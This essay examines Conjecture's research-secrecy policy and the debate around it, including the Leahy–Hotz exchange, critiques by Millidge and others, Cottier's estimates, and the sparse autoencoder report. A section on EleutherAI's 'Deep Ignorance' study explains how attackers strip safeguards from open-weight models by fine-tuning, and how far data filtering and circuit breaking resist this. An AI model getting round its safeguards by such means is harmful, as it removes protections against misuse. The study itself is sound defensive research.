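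Leahy agreed that a small group controlling a superintelligence would be terrible, but he did not expect that to happen. He argued that nobody knows how to control such systems, so a world with many of them would contain many uncontrolled systems competing with one another, and humans would lose out. He also thought that more than a hundred organisations already had enough computing power to do catastrophic damage if they had the right software. If he was right, keeping that software from spreading was one of the few protections left.

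He then asked Hotz about a hypothetical case close to Conjecture's own. If the two of them discovered a far better algorithm in a basement and nobody else had it, should they post it on GitHub? Hotz said they should, immediately, because if they tried to keep it secret, the government would take it and the worst people would end up with it.

Conjecture's own calculations give some support to the first half of this answer, since the company expected secrets to leak as more people learned them. Its policy also left defence against spies for later. But Hotz's conclusion also depends on his belief that no discovery would improve AI by much more than a factor of ten. He thought an advantage of that size would not upset the balance of power, so publishing the discovery would be safe. Leahy considered much larger jumps plausible, though not the most likely outcome. If he is right, publishing the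 algorithm might give catastrophic power to anyone who downloaded it.

They also disagreed about attack and defence. Hotz accepted that some people who wanted to kill humanity would get hold of anything he published. He compared this to Signal, the encrypted messaging service, which he considered a great benefit even though terrorists use it. Leahy asked what he would do if AI made it possible to build a weapon at home against which there was no defence. Hotz replied that everyone would then die regardless, and that the coordination needed to prevent it would be a tyranny worse than death. Leahy thought people could agree on narrow prohibitions without tyranny.

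Hotz made his best point against secrecy almost in passing, while discussing limits on computing power. He said he would support a rule that no organisation could hold more than half of the world's total, or perhaps a fifth. Leahy objected that some organisations also had far better software, and said that, having trained very large models, he knew many tricks that open-source developers lacked. Hotz suggested forcing those organisations to publish their software. Leahy called this a legitimate conclusion to draw from his objection, but did not accept it.

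The exchange shows a difficulty for Conjecture's position. If secret techniques give a few companies an advantage that others cannot see, keeping them secret helps to concentrate power. Conjecture was too small to dominate anyone, but the same policy at a leading company would have a much larger effect. Leahy would presumably answer that the leading companies should be stopped too. The case for secrecy would then depend on political action that a company policy cannot bring about.

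### Safeguards inside open models

Leahy also asked Hotz whether he could make an openly available model impossible to trick into misbehaving, and Hotz said he could not. This is a serious problem for anyone who publishes a model's parameters, since users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. This problem has since become one of EleutherAI's main research subjects.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it never learned the dangerous material. The team, which included Biderman, came mostly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Developers usually train a model on everything and then teach it to refuse harmful requests. Other researchers had found that an attacker could consistently undo such measures with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set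 of texts).

The team chose knowledge related to biological weapons as its test case and filtered the training data in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for words on a list of suspicious terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and removed those that it judged to be dangerous.

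The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training text.

They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They measured dangerous knowledge with a public multiple-choice biology test, which stands in for the truly hazardous facts. Guessing would score 25%, and they trained the unfiltered model until it reached about 50%. The filtered models scored much lower and showed no loss of general ability.

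O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by training them on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training (a token is a word or part of a word), more than ten times as much as models protected by the best existing methods. That is still only about 1/1,800 of the text in the original training run, so an attacker who could gather more text might succeed for far less than the cost of training a new model.

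Even perfect filtering would not stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody supplies, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, an existing technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

O'Brien and colleagues published their code and both filtered and unfiltered models so that other researchers could compare them. EleutherAI still describes its purpose as making AI safer by "training and releasing" what other researchers need. It and FAR.AI, another safety organisation, run a programme on safer training for open-weight models. EleutherAI still works mainly on its public Discord server, though it now asks people who are just learning about AI research to mostly observe.

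Conjecture tried to limit who learned a dangerous fact, while EleutherAI was now trying to limit what a published model could learn. This kind of filter works only if someone can identify the dangerous subject in advance, which is possible for biological weapons. But Conjecture was worried about discoveries that make AI itself more powerful, and a model without knowledge of viruses but with its general ability intact is just as useful to anyone trying to build a better one.

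## How AI safety researchers received the policy

Most of the safety researchers who responded to the policy already agreed with Conjecture that some AI research is dangerous to publish. Unlike Biderman and Hotz, they argued about how much to hide, who should decide, and whether anyone could trust Conjecture to follow its own rules.

### Feedback from outside researchers

When Conjecture posted the policy, it thanked eight outsiders for their feedback: Steve Byrnes, Paul Christiano, Leo Gao, Evan Hubinger, Daniel Kokotajlo, Vanessa Kosoy, John Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Several were among the best-known people in AI safety.

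The list of eight reviewers doesn't show that any of them approved of the policy. Conjecture did not say which reviewers had disagreed with parts of the draft, or about what. Yudkowsky had already rejected its use of the word "infohazard", and Kosoy had favoured publishing most results until a group was close to building safe AGI. Conjecture was also considering four of the eight as outside approvers for publication, so it had at least shown its rules to people who might apply them.

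Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, commented on Leahy, Black and colleagues' (2022) November review of Conjecture's first eight months. He called the policy and some of the company's other writing "pretty thoughtful", though he disagreed with some of it. He had feared much worse, and said he had put an 87% chance on the team being less competent at alignment than it turned out to be. He recalled that his main advice, when the team visited his offices in the San Francisco Bay Area, was to publish its ideas so that he and others could evaluate them. He was glad it had done some of this and thought it could do more.

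Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wanted the same thing. In the same thread he strongly supported Conjecture's plan to publish rougher work sooner. He noted that academics have a reason to hide partial results, because a rival who publishes first can damage their careers. Conjecture's staff mostly weren't planning academic careers, so they had less to lose by sharing. Neither man asked the company to publish ideas it considered dangerous, but both thought it underestimated how much it gained from being read.

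### Calls for stricter secrecy

Other writers thought the whole field was publishing far too much. One, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that did not discuss Conjecture, urged people to stop publishing ideas and research about AI and to share them only in private with trusted alignment researchers.

The author believed that building an aligned superintelligence is much harder than building any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more money, are working on the latter. The author therefore argued that researchers should ask whether a result helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and thought almost nothing passes that test, because any design for an aligned system is only a few changes away from an unaligned one, and a technique that makes AI helpful makes it helpful to everyone. The author also rejected the excuse that an idea is already public, arguing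 that if a concept is 85% of the way to being known by everyone who could use it, there is still some benefit in not pushing it to 87%.

This last point is also Conjecture's reason for hiding its interest in published training methods. Conjecture and the author disagreed about most other things. Leahy expected to release nearly all of Conjecture's interpretability research, while the author gave interpretability as an example of what people should stop posting.

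The author's weakest argument was that publishing mostly helps other researchers, because caring about alignment probably goes with clear thinking and alignment researchers are therefore more likely to have the ideas they need already. Even if people who care about alignment do think more clearly, their field is small and young, and clear thinking has left many of its problems unsolved. The author also conceded that no infrastructure existed for sharing research privately, and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves or, if they couldn't, to find another occupation. Alignment researchers who followed this advice would be working alone. Conjecture's private level was an attempt to provide the missing infrastructure by allowing the company to share a project with a group such as Redwood.

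In December 2023, Thane Ruthenis proposed a different rule in a post collected on LessWrong's *Information Hazards* page. People who learn something only because an alignment researcher told them should not pass it on if it would be dangerous according to other people's views of AI risk, even if they disagree with those views. One reader called this a terrible policy and asked why, if Alice tells someone about her research, Bob should decide whether it can be shared when he has nothing to do with it. The reader added that some people think everything is hazardous. The Effective Altruism Forum poster comes close to thinking this, so under Ruthenis's rule that one person's opinion could stop nearly everyone who heard about research this way from sharing it. Conjecture also let the most cautious person decide, but only among the members of a project.

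### Why Millidge turned against infohazard norms

Beren Millidge was head of research at Conjecture from September 2022 to May 2023, according to his CV, and worked under its secrecy policy. In August 2023 he wrote on his blog that he had once been "pretty sold" on keeping potentially hazardous ideas secret, but that seeing the practice had turned him against it except in rare cases.

Millidge's essay described failures he had observed in the AI safety community and in organisations generally, and did not name Conjecture. His eight months there probably influenced the essay, but it isn't a report on the company. In July he had also co-founded Zyphra, which he now describes on his website as "an open superintelligence company", so openness suited him professionally.

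Millidge's central argument is about incentives. Someone who says "I have an idea, but it's too dangerous to share" appears both clever and responsible, and nobody can check the claim without hearing the idea. The person therefore gains standing if the idea is good and loses nothing if it is worthless. Millidge compares this to a market in which nobody can bet against a share, so the price stays too high.

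The argument works even if everyone is honest. Let *s* be the standing a researcher gains by calling an idea hazardous, *k* the standing lost if the idea turns out to be a dud, *b* the probability that it is a dud, and *c* the probability that anyone finds out. Making the claim pays whenever:

*s* > *b* × *c* × *k*

Suppose an idea has a 90% chance of being a dud, and the penalty for being caught wrong is ten times the benefit of calling it hazardous. If there is a one in five chance that someone checks, the expected penalty is 1.8 times the benefit, so a sensible person keeps quiet. If the chance is one in fifty, the expected penalty is only 0.18 times the benefit, so making the claim is worthwhile. As the chance of a check approaches zero, people have a reason to call almost anything hazardous.

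Secrecy also distorts what people believe about their own ideas. Millidge said that people who thought they had found a hazardous idea rarely searched the literature properly, since they did not intend to pursue it. When someone later told him the secret, he often recognised a technique that had been public for years and had worked only sometimes. An apparent gap in the literature may be an idea that several doctoral students tried without success, because negative results are hard to publish. People who never learn that their idea has already been tried come to think that powerful ideas are easy to find.

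Millidge gave no examples of these rediscovered ideas. After a reader posted part of the essay on LessWrong under the title *the problem with infohazards as a concept*, someone asked for some. The only answer came from a reader who admitted to not being "on the inside" but had heard that people at Conjecture came up with chain-of-thought prompting and decided it was hazardous shortly before others published it. According to Leahy, this happened at EleutherAI, so the reader had probably confused the two. The example also counts against Millidge's claim that most secret ideas are duds, because chain-of-thought prompting works very well. His claim is plausible, but it depends on his own testimony.

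Part of his criticism does not apply to Conjecture's policy. The company had engineers and its own models, and the policy advised staff to start a secret project to find out how hazardous an idea was. Leahy and the other project members could see the result, so the chance of discovery inside the company was well above zero.

Conjecture worried that people would be too embarrassed to ask for secrecy, so it wrote that keeping something secret should cost "zero social capital", and its coordinator accepted requests by default. Removing the embarrassment helps if people usually ask too rarely, but makes things worse if Millidge is right that they claim too many hazards. Neither side offered figures on which mistake is more common. Conjecture told staff that access to secrets was no sign of status, but Millidge thought people would link the two anyway, because being on a secret project shows that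 the managers trust you.

### Four conditions for secrecy

Millidge wanted people to call an idea an infohazard only when they had strong empirical evidence for it. He set four conditions, all of which the idea had to meet. Conjecture's policy differed from him on every one:

| Millidge's condition | Conjecture's rule |
|---|---|
| The idea advances capabilities more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference | A project should start as secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities |
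| It works on real systems at scale | Staff should assume an idea is hazardous until they have checked |
| The machine learning community does not already know it | Even interest in a published technique for faster training can be a hazard |
| It has no bearing on safety | The policy covers discoveries made during alignment research |

An alignment researcher in the LessWrong discussion objected mainly to the second condition. The researcher compared today's AI systems to aeroplanes and the AI that will transform the world to a rocket. Early rockets will fly much worse than aeroplanes, and for a long time they won't fly at all because nobody has invented the fuel. Inventing the fuel would be progress towards a rocket even though it wouldn't improve aeroplanes. The researcher thought the most hazardous AI work in the world was obscure theoretical neuroscience, because a full understanding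 of the brain would be a recipe for advanced AI and each small piece brings that closer.

The objection is right that a hazard can exist before there is strong evidence of it, but it offers no usable test. Nearly any finding about the brain could be part of the recipe, so a researcher who takes the possibility seriously would have to hide all of them. The same commenter acknowledged that it is generally very hard to decide whether something is a hazard.

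Much of the disagreement goes away if the decision to hold an idea back during testing is separated from the decision to keep it secret afterward. Millidge's second condition can't guide the first decision, because a team can't know that an idea works at scale until it has tested it, and under his rule the team has no reason to keep quiet in the meantime. For the second decision, his conditions supply a standard for releasing ideas, which Conjecture's policy lacked.

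In an invented example, Ana found a change to a network that made it easier to interpret and cut its training time by a third. When she first noticed the effect on a small model, the finding would not have met Millidge's second condition for secrecy. Priya's larger test would have satisfied that condition, and the third would have held until another laboratory published the same trick. The finding would never have met the fourth condition, because it helped interpretability research. Millidge would have let Ana publish after the test, while Conjecture's rules kept her finding secret for a year and would have allowed her colleagues to keep it secret indefinitely.

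The fourth condition is the strictest, because almost any capability gain from alignment work has some bearing on alignment. An alignment team following Millidge's rule would therefore hide almost nothing. He did allow exceptions for extreme cases, writing that nobody should share a completely new technique that speeds up training by a factor of 100.

His critic proposed asking instead whether capabilities researchers would find and publish the idea anyway before transformative AI arrives. If they would, the discoverer can wait and work on something else. Waiting does little harm if the idea is wrong, but the discoverer never learns that it was wrong, which is how Millidge thought people came to overrate their secrets.

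The critic also suspected that Millidge's experience was unusual because he had worked close to mainstream capabilities research, at a company that, as the critic understood it, wanted to be ahead of everyone else in some respects. Conjecture had said it did not want to push the frontier. If the critic was right, the conditions might suit a company like Conjecture better than a theorist.

### Lone discoverers and crowded fields

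Millidge also thought that strict secrecy relies on a mistaken picture of science in which a few geniuses solve the important problems. He argued that progress comes from many people building on one another's work. Einstein was a patent clerk when he made his first great discoveries, and could not have made them if physicists had circulated their results only among professors at a few elite universities. Most of the people who advanced machine learning after 2012 were not experts in it at the time. Sharing secrets within a trusted circle, the usual remedy, would overload the circle with requests and exclude the people most likely to have the next idea.

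The LessWrong discussion became a dispute about Claude Shannon, who published the mathematical theory of information in the 1940s. Some readers thought he was a clear case of a lone discoverer. He showed that any communication line has a capacity measurable in bits, whatever kind of message it carries, at a time when most engineers assumed that different kinds of message needed different kinds of line. Others replied that Ralph Hartley had published on the subject in 1928, and that somebody would have invented error-correcting codes soon after computers made them useful. Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, invented the first efficient code.

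One reader contrasted this with the transistor, also invented at Bell Labs. Its inventors worried that other groups, such as one at Purdue University, would invent it first.

A secret like the transistor lasts until the nearest rival finishes, while one like Shannon's information theory might last for years. Before publishing, a researcher could roughly judge how long a secret would last by asking whether other groups are working on the same problem. Nobody raced Shannon, because hardly anyone had noticed the problem he solved. By this test, most ways of training language models more cheaply look like the transistor, since every large developer wants them. Millidge likewise thought that capabilities research was an efficient market in which others had already tried most simple ideas.

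Another reader pointed out that his argument about geniuses supports secrecy in one respect. If progress depends on large numbers of people, a small group that keeps a dangerous idea to itself can do much less with it than the whole world could.

Millidge argued that alignment researchers would fall further behind if they hid their results from one another, because capabilities researchers are more numerous, share their work freely and find out quickly whether an idea works. A reader answered that the same imbalance makes publishing dangerous, because a new insight into how networks function will probably help someone build a stronger system before anyone uses it to align one. On this view, the alignment community's only advantage over the much larger capabilities community is its secrets.

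Another commenter in the thread suggested asking whether hiding an idea would delay capabilities research by more than the secrecy procedures would delay alignment research. For example, if an idea would speed up capabilities work by 10% and others would rediscover it in six months, hiding it delays capabilities by about 18 days. If the procedures delay alignment research by a month, and a day's delay to each matters equally, secrecy isn't worth it. The commenter estimated that there were 10 to 100 times as many capabilities researchers as alignment researchers, which makes early rediscovery likely. But secrecy is worth it for an idea that would speed up capabilities work a lot and is hard to find.

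### Whether anyone could rely on the policy

Millidge also objected that secrecy implies a lack of trust, and asked why a company would hire someone it does not trust with an idea. Conjecture could answer that its silos were meant to contain honest mistakes.

He was more worried that leaders could abuse secrecy to gain power. If they can say their reasons are too dangerous to share, nobody can question them. They can also use secrecy to keep staff from comparing notes or to justify threats against a whistleblower. The narrow scope of Conjecture's policy gave some protection, but an employee who suspected an abuse would have had to report it to the person in charge of the secrets.

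In June 2023, two anonymous writers applied this worry to Conjecture in a long critique. One was a technical safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They thought dividing secrets among small groups was fairly standard, and compared it to what hedge funds and classified projects do. But they considered Conjecture's policy among the most restrictive at any AI company, and stricter than they would advocate.

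Critics argued that the policy gave Leahy even more power than the head of a technology company usually has. Only he could see everything, and other staff might not know about large parts of the company's work. Employees would therefore struggle to judge its strategy, and might not know whether Conjecture was adding to the risk from AI. The critics admitted that they did not know how much of the work was secret in practice.

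This objection is strong because people joined Conjecture to make AI safer. An interpretability researcher there could see that their own project was harmless but had to trust Leahy about the rest, and outsiders knew even less.

One LessWrong reader defended the arrangement, arguing that central control would be dangerous if the person in charge could gain by betraying everyone else, but that Leahy had every selfish reason to avoid destroying the world. The reader trusted the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic for the same reason. Conjecture's own leaders would hardly have accepted this argument, since they accused those three companies of racing to build superintelligence. Wanting to survive also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, which a colleague with the full picture might catch.

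The critics also argued that the policy might not last. As far as they knew, it was not legally binding, and either Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it. The founders held most of the votes, so they could drop it whenever they agreed to. Conjecture asked its staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, but these did not commit the company to keeping the policy. The critics expected investors, who wanted a return, to press for dropping it. They also described Nat Friedman, one of the backers, as a strong supporter of open source and a sceptic about AI safety.

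Another reader thought that merely having a written policy put Conjecture "leagues above" OpenAI and Anthropic. The critics had concerns about both companies, but replied that they had corporate structures with legal force, which Conjecture lacked. A written policy can settle everyday questions that rarely reach a board, such as whether an engineer may ask about a bug in a public channel, but it can't stop a chief executive from abandoning the rules, as a board can.

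The critics thought Conjecture published too much weak research. Their main complaint about its secrecy was that it had not published its plans for cognitive emulation. They suggested showing these plans to a few trusted researchers, and did not call for openness in general.

### Leahy's changes of position

The critics argued that the policy might not last because Leahy had changed his mind about releasing models before. They pointed to his record, from his reversal over GPT-2 in 2019 to Conjecture's strict secrecy.

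Many readers disliked this argument. One called it a poor criticism that made them less inclined to believe the rest, because changing your mind in response to evidence is good and attacking people for it would discourage them from doing so in public. The same reader added that organisations change course all the time, as OpenAI did when it moved from non-profit to for-profit and from open to closed. Another thought the argument's merit depended on whether Leahy had learned something new or had never been certain, and did not know which was true.

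The critics replied that they objected to Leahy going from one extreme to the other without substantial new evidence and with little public explanation. They also thought he tended to state his beliefs too strongly, and cited his 99% confidence that AGI would arrive by 2100. They suggested a cynical reading, that he favoured openness when it brought him money and approval at EleutherAI, and secrecy once he worked among more cautious people. They advised readers to treat the policy as a short-term stance.

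The claim about extremes goes too far, since EleutherAI had also set limits on release, and Leahy had explained his reasons for non-disclosure at some length in 2022. The cynical reading, that he adopted secrecy to please funders in the effective altruism movement, is also hard to test. By the critics' own account, Conjecture mostly failed to raise money from those funders, so if that was his aim, secrecy did not work very well.

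The critics did not need to show that Leahy was insincere. Someone who decides each case on its merits can honestly change their mind later, so a policy they can cancel is only as firm as their current opinion. The critics had presented this as evidence of bad character, which it isn't, but it is a good reason to want an outside check on the policy. The reader's example of OpenAI also supports the critics, because if companies often abandon their founding commitments, nobody should rely on a commitment that a company can drop at will.

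### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture's executives saw a draft of the critique and called it "a hit piece, whether intentional or not". They refused to answer point by point, but objected to inaccuracies, to criticism of strategies they had already abandoned, and to accusations based on private conversations whose details the critics had obscured. They also complained that the critics had called the release of small open models rash while conceding that Leahy's arguments for it were plausible.

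Conjecture also said that most of the critique came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with about 15 grantmakers and with the staff of the FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by Sam Bankman-Fried. It considered these discussions a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had undergone, and objected that the critics were now using them to portray it as closed. The critics answered that more than 90% of the piece came from public information and their own impressions. They softened its tone and removed two details, one about research priorities and one about growth plans.

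Conjecture had a fair complaint that some of the gravest accusations, such as that Leahy told investors and safety funders different stories, came from sources the critics would not identify. Readers could not check these accusations, just as they could not check a claimed infohazard. One reader who had spoken to current and former staff had instead heard that Leahy was very direct with investors about his motives.

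However, the executives did not mention the secrecy policy in their reply. They offered to debate anyone in public, to publish their old conversations with funders if the others agreed, and to help create a questionnaire about safety plans for every AI organisation. They said they had sometimes declined private debates because they preferred to put their opinions on record. None of this conflicts with non-disclosure by default, which covered research and not opinions about strategy. But the executives also did not say who, apart from Leahy, could see everything or stop him from changing the rules.

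### What a better policy could fix

Some objected that only one person could see all of Conjecture's research. Conjecture could have addressed this by giving a second person the same access, as a reader had advised in 2022, ideally someone Leahy could not dismiss. MIRI had a similar rule but, as a non-profit, had no investors, so the worry about commercial pressure applies to Conjecture's for-profit structure rather than to secrecy itself.

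To make the policy harder to revoke, the critics suggested a "springing" arrangement, in which voting control would pass to an independent board after a trigger such as the company reaching a certain valuation or total investment, or signs that AGI was near. The founders would keep their financial stake. A reader doubted that this would make the company more robust. A company as small as Conjecture might never have reached a valuation trigger. To tell whether the company was following its rules, an independent board would have needed to know some of the secrets or employ someone who did.

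Other objections would apply to any organisation that keeps research secret, however well it chooses its coordinator. Outsiders can't correct mistakes they never see, and fewer people can build on the results. Critics of government secrecy have also argued that when managers of secret projects can't call in outside experts, they tend to settle technical disputes by rank and choose the answer that flatters whoever is in charge.

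Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade people. Some people who work on biological threats have complained that advocates who cannot fully explain their reasons for a policy make officials suspicious and invite a backlash. Conjecture was open to the same complaint, as by 2023 it was asking governments to take AI risk seriously.

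## What the policy achieved and what it cost

Keeping a discovery private helps only if it slows other developers. EleutherAI's members had argued that withholding a model would hardly slow anyone, but Conjecture assumed that withholding ideas would slow others. In December 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, published estimates of how much developers' decisions to publish or withhold had changed the pace of AI development.

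### How much withholding slows others

Cottier studied nine large language models, most of them similar to GPT-3. He recorded which technical details, code, data and parameters each developer had published, and looked at how long some of the projects had taken and what they had borrowed from others. He then estimated how a different decision would have changed the schedule. His estimates are his own best guesses, informed by public records and a few conversations with people in the industry. For each, he gave a range that he was 90% confident contained the true value.

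| Information | Model affected | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | GPT-NeoX-20B | Two months sooner | One to six months |
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | Meta's OPT-175B | Two weeks sooner | One to six weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them, if others had published them | GPT-NeoX-20B | Four weeks sooner | One to ten weeks |
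| GPT-3's training settings, which OpenAI did publish | GPT-NeoX-20B | Two weeks saved | Zero to six weeks |

EleutherAI's volunteers worked on their training code for more than a year, mostly in their spare time. OpenAI's code would have saved them much of that time, though they would still have had to adapt it to their own machines. Meta had full-time engineers, whose project log covers only about 11 weeks. By these estimates, OpenAI's secrecy delayed the volunteers about four times as long as it delayed Meta.

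Frontier companies lost even less. Cottier was 90% confident that publishing training code long after the event speeds up the leading developers by no more than a month, because they already have their own. He also thought that releasing the parameters of models like GPT-3 had probably not sped up the development of more advanced models much. The open copies came about two years after the originals, when the leading developers had already built better models. This supports EleutherAI's defence of its releases.

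However, Cottier thought code would matter a great deal if it contained a major efficiency improvement that was new even to a leading developer. He found no strong example among his cases. Most of them were attempts to reproduce something OpenAI had already announced, so the study provides little evidence about unannounced discoveries, which were Conjecture's main worry.

Cottier's research suggests that Conjecture was guarding the right kind of information. He concluded that published technical details had spread the ability to build large language models more than published code, data or parameters had. He estimated that knowing GPT-3's training settings saved a team about 8% of the computing cost of replicating it (interval 1% to 20%), or roughly $440,000. Developers nearly always published such details, probably because they made results more credible and helped attract researchers. Conjecture's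 policy covered these details, while EleutherAI's stated limit on release covered only very large models.

With about 20 people, Conjecture probably could not have changed the pace of the field much by keeping its research secret. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people worldwide are trying to make models cheaper and more powerful, and that Conjecture's 20 are as productive as the rest. Permanently withholding a year's findings would then set the field back by 1% of a year's progress, or about four days. Rediscovery by others would shorten the delay.

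Suppose there are 200 alignment researchers, a tenth as many. The same 20 people would then account for 10% of alignment progress, so hiding their alignment results would set that field back by more than five weeks a year. On these numbers, a small safety company that withholds a result useful to both fields slows alignment far more than capabilities, unless the result is much more useful for capabilities.

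This calculation treats all discoveries as equal, but one like Chinchilla matters more than a great many ordinary papers. A small group can make such a discovery, as EleutherAI's volunteers did with chain-of-thought prompting, by Leahy's account. Secrecy at a small laboratory is therefore best understood as insurance for the rare case in which it discovers something important. Such a policy would almost never produce a visible benefit, even if it was worth having.

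### What Conjecture published

Conjecture still published a good deal. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* page lists 59 posts, including some by outsiders about the company. The posts include technical studies of how transformers work, essays on the philosophy of alignment, a survey of staff opinions on AGI timelines, and proposals for AI safety.

In the November 2022 review of their first eight months, Leahy and colleagues wrote that most of their work had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". The interpretability team had proposed studying networks through geometric regions called polytopes instead of individual neurons, but the company had so far seen negligible practical value in this. A popular post describing models like GPT as simulators had perhaps sharpened people's intuitions, but experienced alignment researchers had not found it helpful. Refine, a programme for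 independent researchers, had introduced its five participants to the field but had not produced the radically different research plans that Conjecture wanted, and the company decided not to run it again soon.

Conjecture blamed its slow progress partly on polishing results to impress funders and avoid embarrassment, not on secrecy. Its engineers had built software for running large models that the company considered comparable to that of many large industry labs, but it counted this as a means to alignment research, not progress in itself.

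The review is unusually candid and makes some of the fears about Conjecture's secrets look less plausible. A company hiding a major alignment breakthrough would be unlikely to have written it. The founders could still have been hiding a capabilities discovery, since they were measuring only their progress on alignment.

### The sparse autoencoder report

A few weeks later Conjecture published its most influential research, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge wrote it, labelled it an interim report and posted it before finishing the project.

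Conjecture's researchers were working on a problem called superposition. A network seems to represent many more concepts, or features, than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A single neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher who looks at neurons one by one cannot tell what the network represents. Anthropic, an AI company that does a lot of interpretability research, had recently demonstrated superposition in small models.

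Only a few features should be active at any moment, and the team used this to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's internal activity from a long list of candidate features, called a dictionary, while using as few of them as possible. Let *x* be the list of neuron activities at one moment. The autoencoder first computes how strongly each candidate is present:

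*c* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*W* and *b* are numbers that it learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It then rebuilds the activity as *Dc*, where each column of *D* is one candidate feature. Training minimises:

‖*x* − *Dc*‖² + *α* × (sum of the entries of *c*)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number *α* sets the balance.

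Nobody knows a real network's true features in advance, so the team first made artificial data. They chose random directions as the true features, twice as many as the data had dimensions, and combined a few at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to appear together. The autoencoder never saw the true features. After training, the team matched each true feature to the most similar learned feature and averaged the similarities.

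The method worked better than they had expected. It recovered the true features almost completely when *α* was in the right range, which spanned nearly a factor of ten. It also worked when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary, so a researcher who doesn't know the number of features can choose a large dictionary.

The team then tried the method on a small language model they had trained on the Wikipedia portion of the Pile, EleutherAI's open dataset. The results looked quite different from those on the artificial data, and dictionaries of different sizes learned rather different features. The team could not tell whether they had found the model's real features. They very tentatively estimated that a model with 256 dimensions had more than 100,000 features, and warned that the method might take more computation than training the model itself.

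Conjecture did not publish the code. The report's stated reason was to reduce the work of publishing interim results, not that the code was dangerous. Outsiders then had to write their own. In June 2023, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the experiments on artificial data and put its code online because the original was proprietary. Sharkey, who had by then left Conjecture, answered questions from its team. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and another researcher, Adam Shai, had already replicated the work separately. The program is small, so this probably took each of them days or weeks, not months, but at least three people or teams did the same job.

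### Who built on the report

Conjecture's former researchers and others soon got better results. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (April 2023) reported progress on a very small language model. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues then applied the method to larger models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024), and found that the resulting features were on average easier to interpret than neurons. Sharkey supervised the project, and EleutherAI lists the paper on its website.

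Anthropic published its own study in October 2023. Its researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activity from a tiny model with 512 neurons to break the activity down into as many as 131,000 features. They described the earlier interim reports as independent investigations prompted by Anthropic's paper on superposition. However, Bricken had commented on Conjecture's report before publication.

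About a year after the report, one of its authors estimated that it had sped up this line of interpretability research by between 0.1 and 4 months. He also thought that Conjecture's policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results" was partly vindicated by two teams having pursued the idea in parallel. He was judging his own work, but the modest estimate seems plausible. If Anthropic's team would have reached the same method anyway, publishing it sped up the research by a few months at most. The likelihood of rediscovery limits the effect of publishing as well as that of secrecy.

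The author also regretted that many people had read too much into the figure of 100,000 features despite the warnings. The language model results were underwhelming, probably because the team had not trained the autoencoders for long enough. The penalty on using features also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly each one is present. One reader showed this with a single feature whose true value is 2. If the loss for a guess *g* is (*g* − 2)² + *g*, the best guess is 1.5.

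The method's contribution to safety is less certain. Sparse autoencoders were a popular tool by 2025, but that year *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cast doubt on the usual ways of judging them. The researchers applied the method to transformers with random parameters, which had learned nothing, and got broadly the same quality scores as for trained models. A good score is therefore poor evidence that the features are concepts the model actually uses. By January 2025 Sharkey was at Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field's unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

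The follow-up teams used the method to understand models, not to strengthen them. On this evidence, Conjecture was right to publish the report. It sped up interpretability research somewhat, and the harm it might have caused did not appear. Leahy had expected to release most of the company's interpretability work, so the policy worked as he intended here. We can't learn much from this case about the results the company held back.

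### Whether interpretability research should be public

In early 2023, safety researchers were arguing about whether it was wise to publish even research on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's internal mechanisms in detail. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan collected opinions in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023). They thought that understanding a system better usually makes it easier to improve, and that an interpretability tool good enough to help alignment would probably help capabilities in proportion. The lack of known harm from the field might therefore only mean that its tools were still bad.

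They recommended first sharing work with high potential to advance capabilities among a few trusted people, and publishing the rest widely. They also warned that a few decisions would account for most of the impact, so a researcher who had safely published five minor results should not conclude that a major one would be safe. Their approach is close to Conjecture's system of disclosure levels, except that publication is the normal outcome.

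The contributors disagreed about how far to go:

- Nate Soares of MIRI would ideally have created a large interpretability community that shared its research freely inside but not with the rest of the world, and whose members promised not to use it to advance capabilities.
- Nanda wanted a large public field with many academics in it, and thought that trying to do no harm at all was an unrealistic standard. He advised newcomers to stop worrying, since a first project was very unlikely to make models more powerful.
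- Stephen Casper, then at MIT, pointed out that many techniques for making a network easier to interpret make it perform worse. He thought that researchers should often avoid work that was too risky to publish.
- A researcher who signed as Lucius thought that alignment needed enough understanding to write a language model as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected that level of insight to bring large gains in capabilities too, and wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them.

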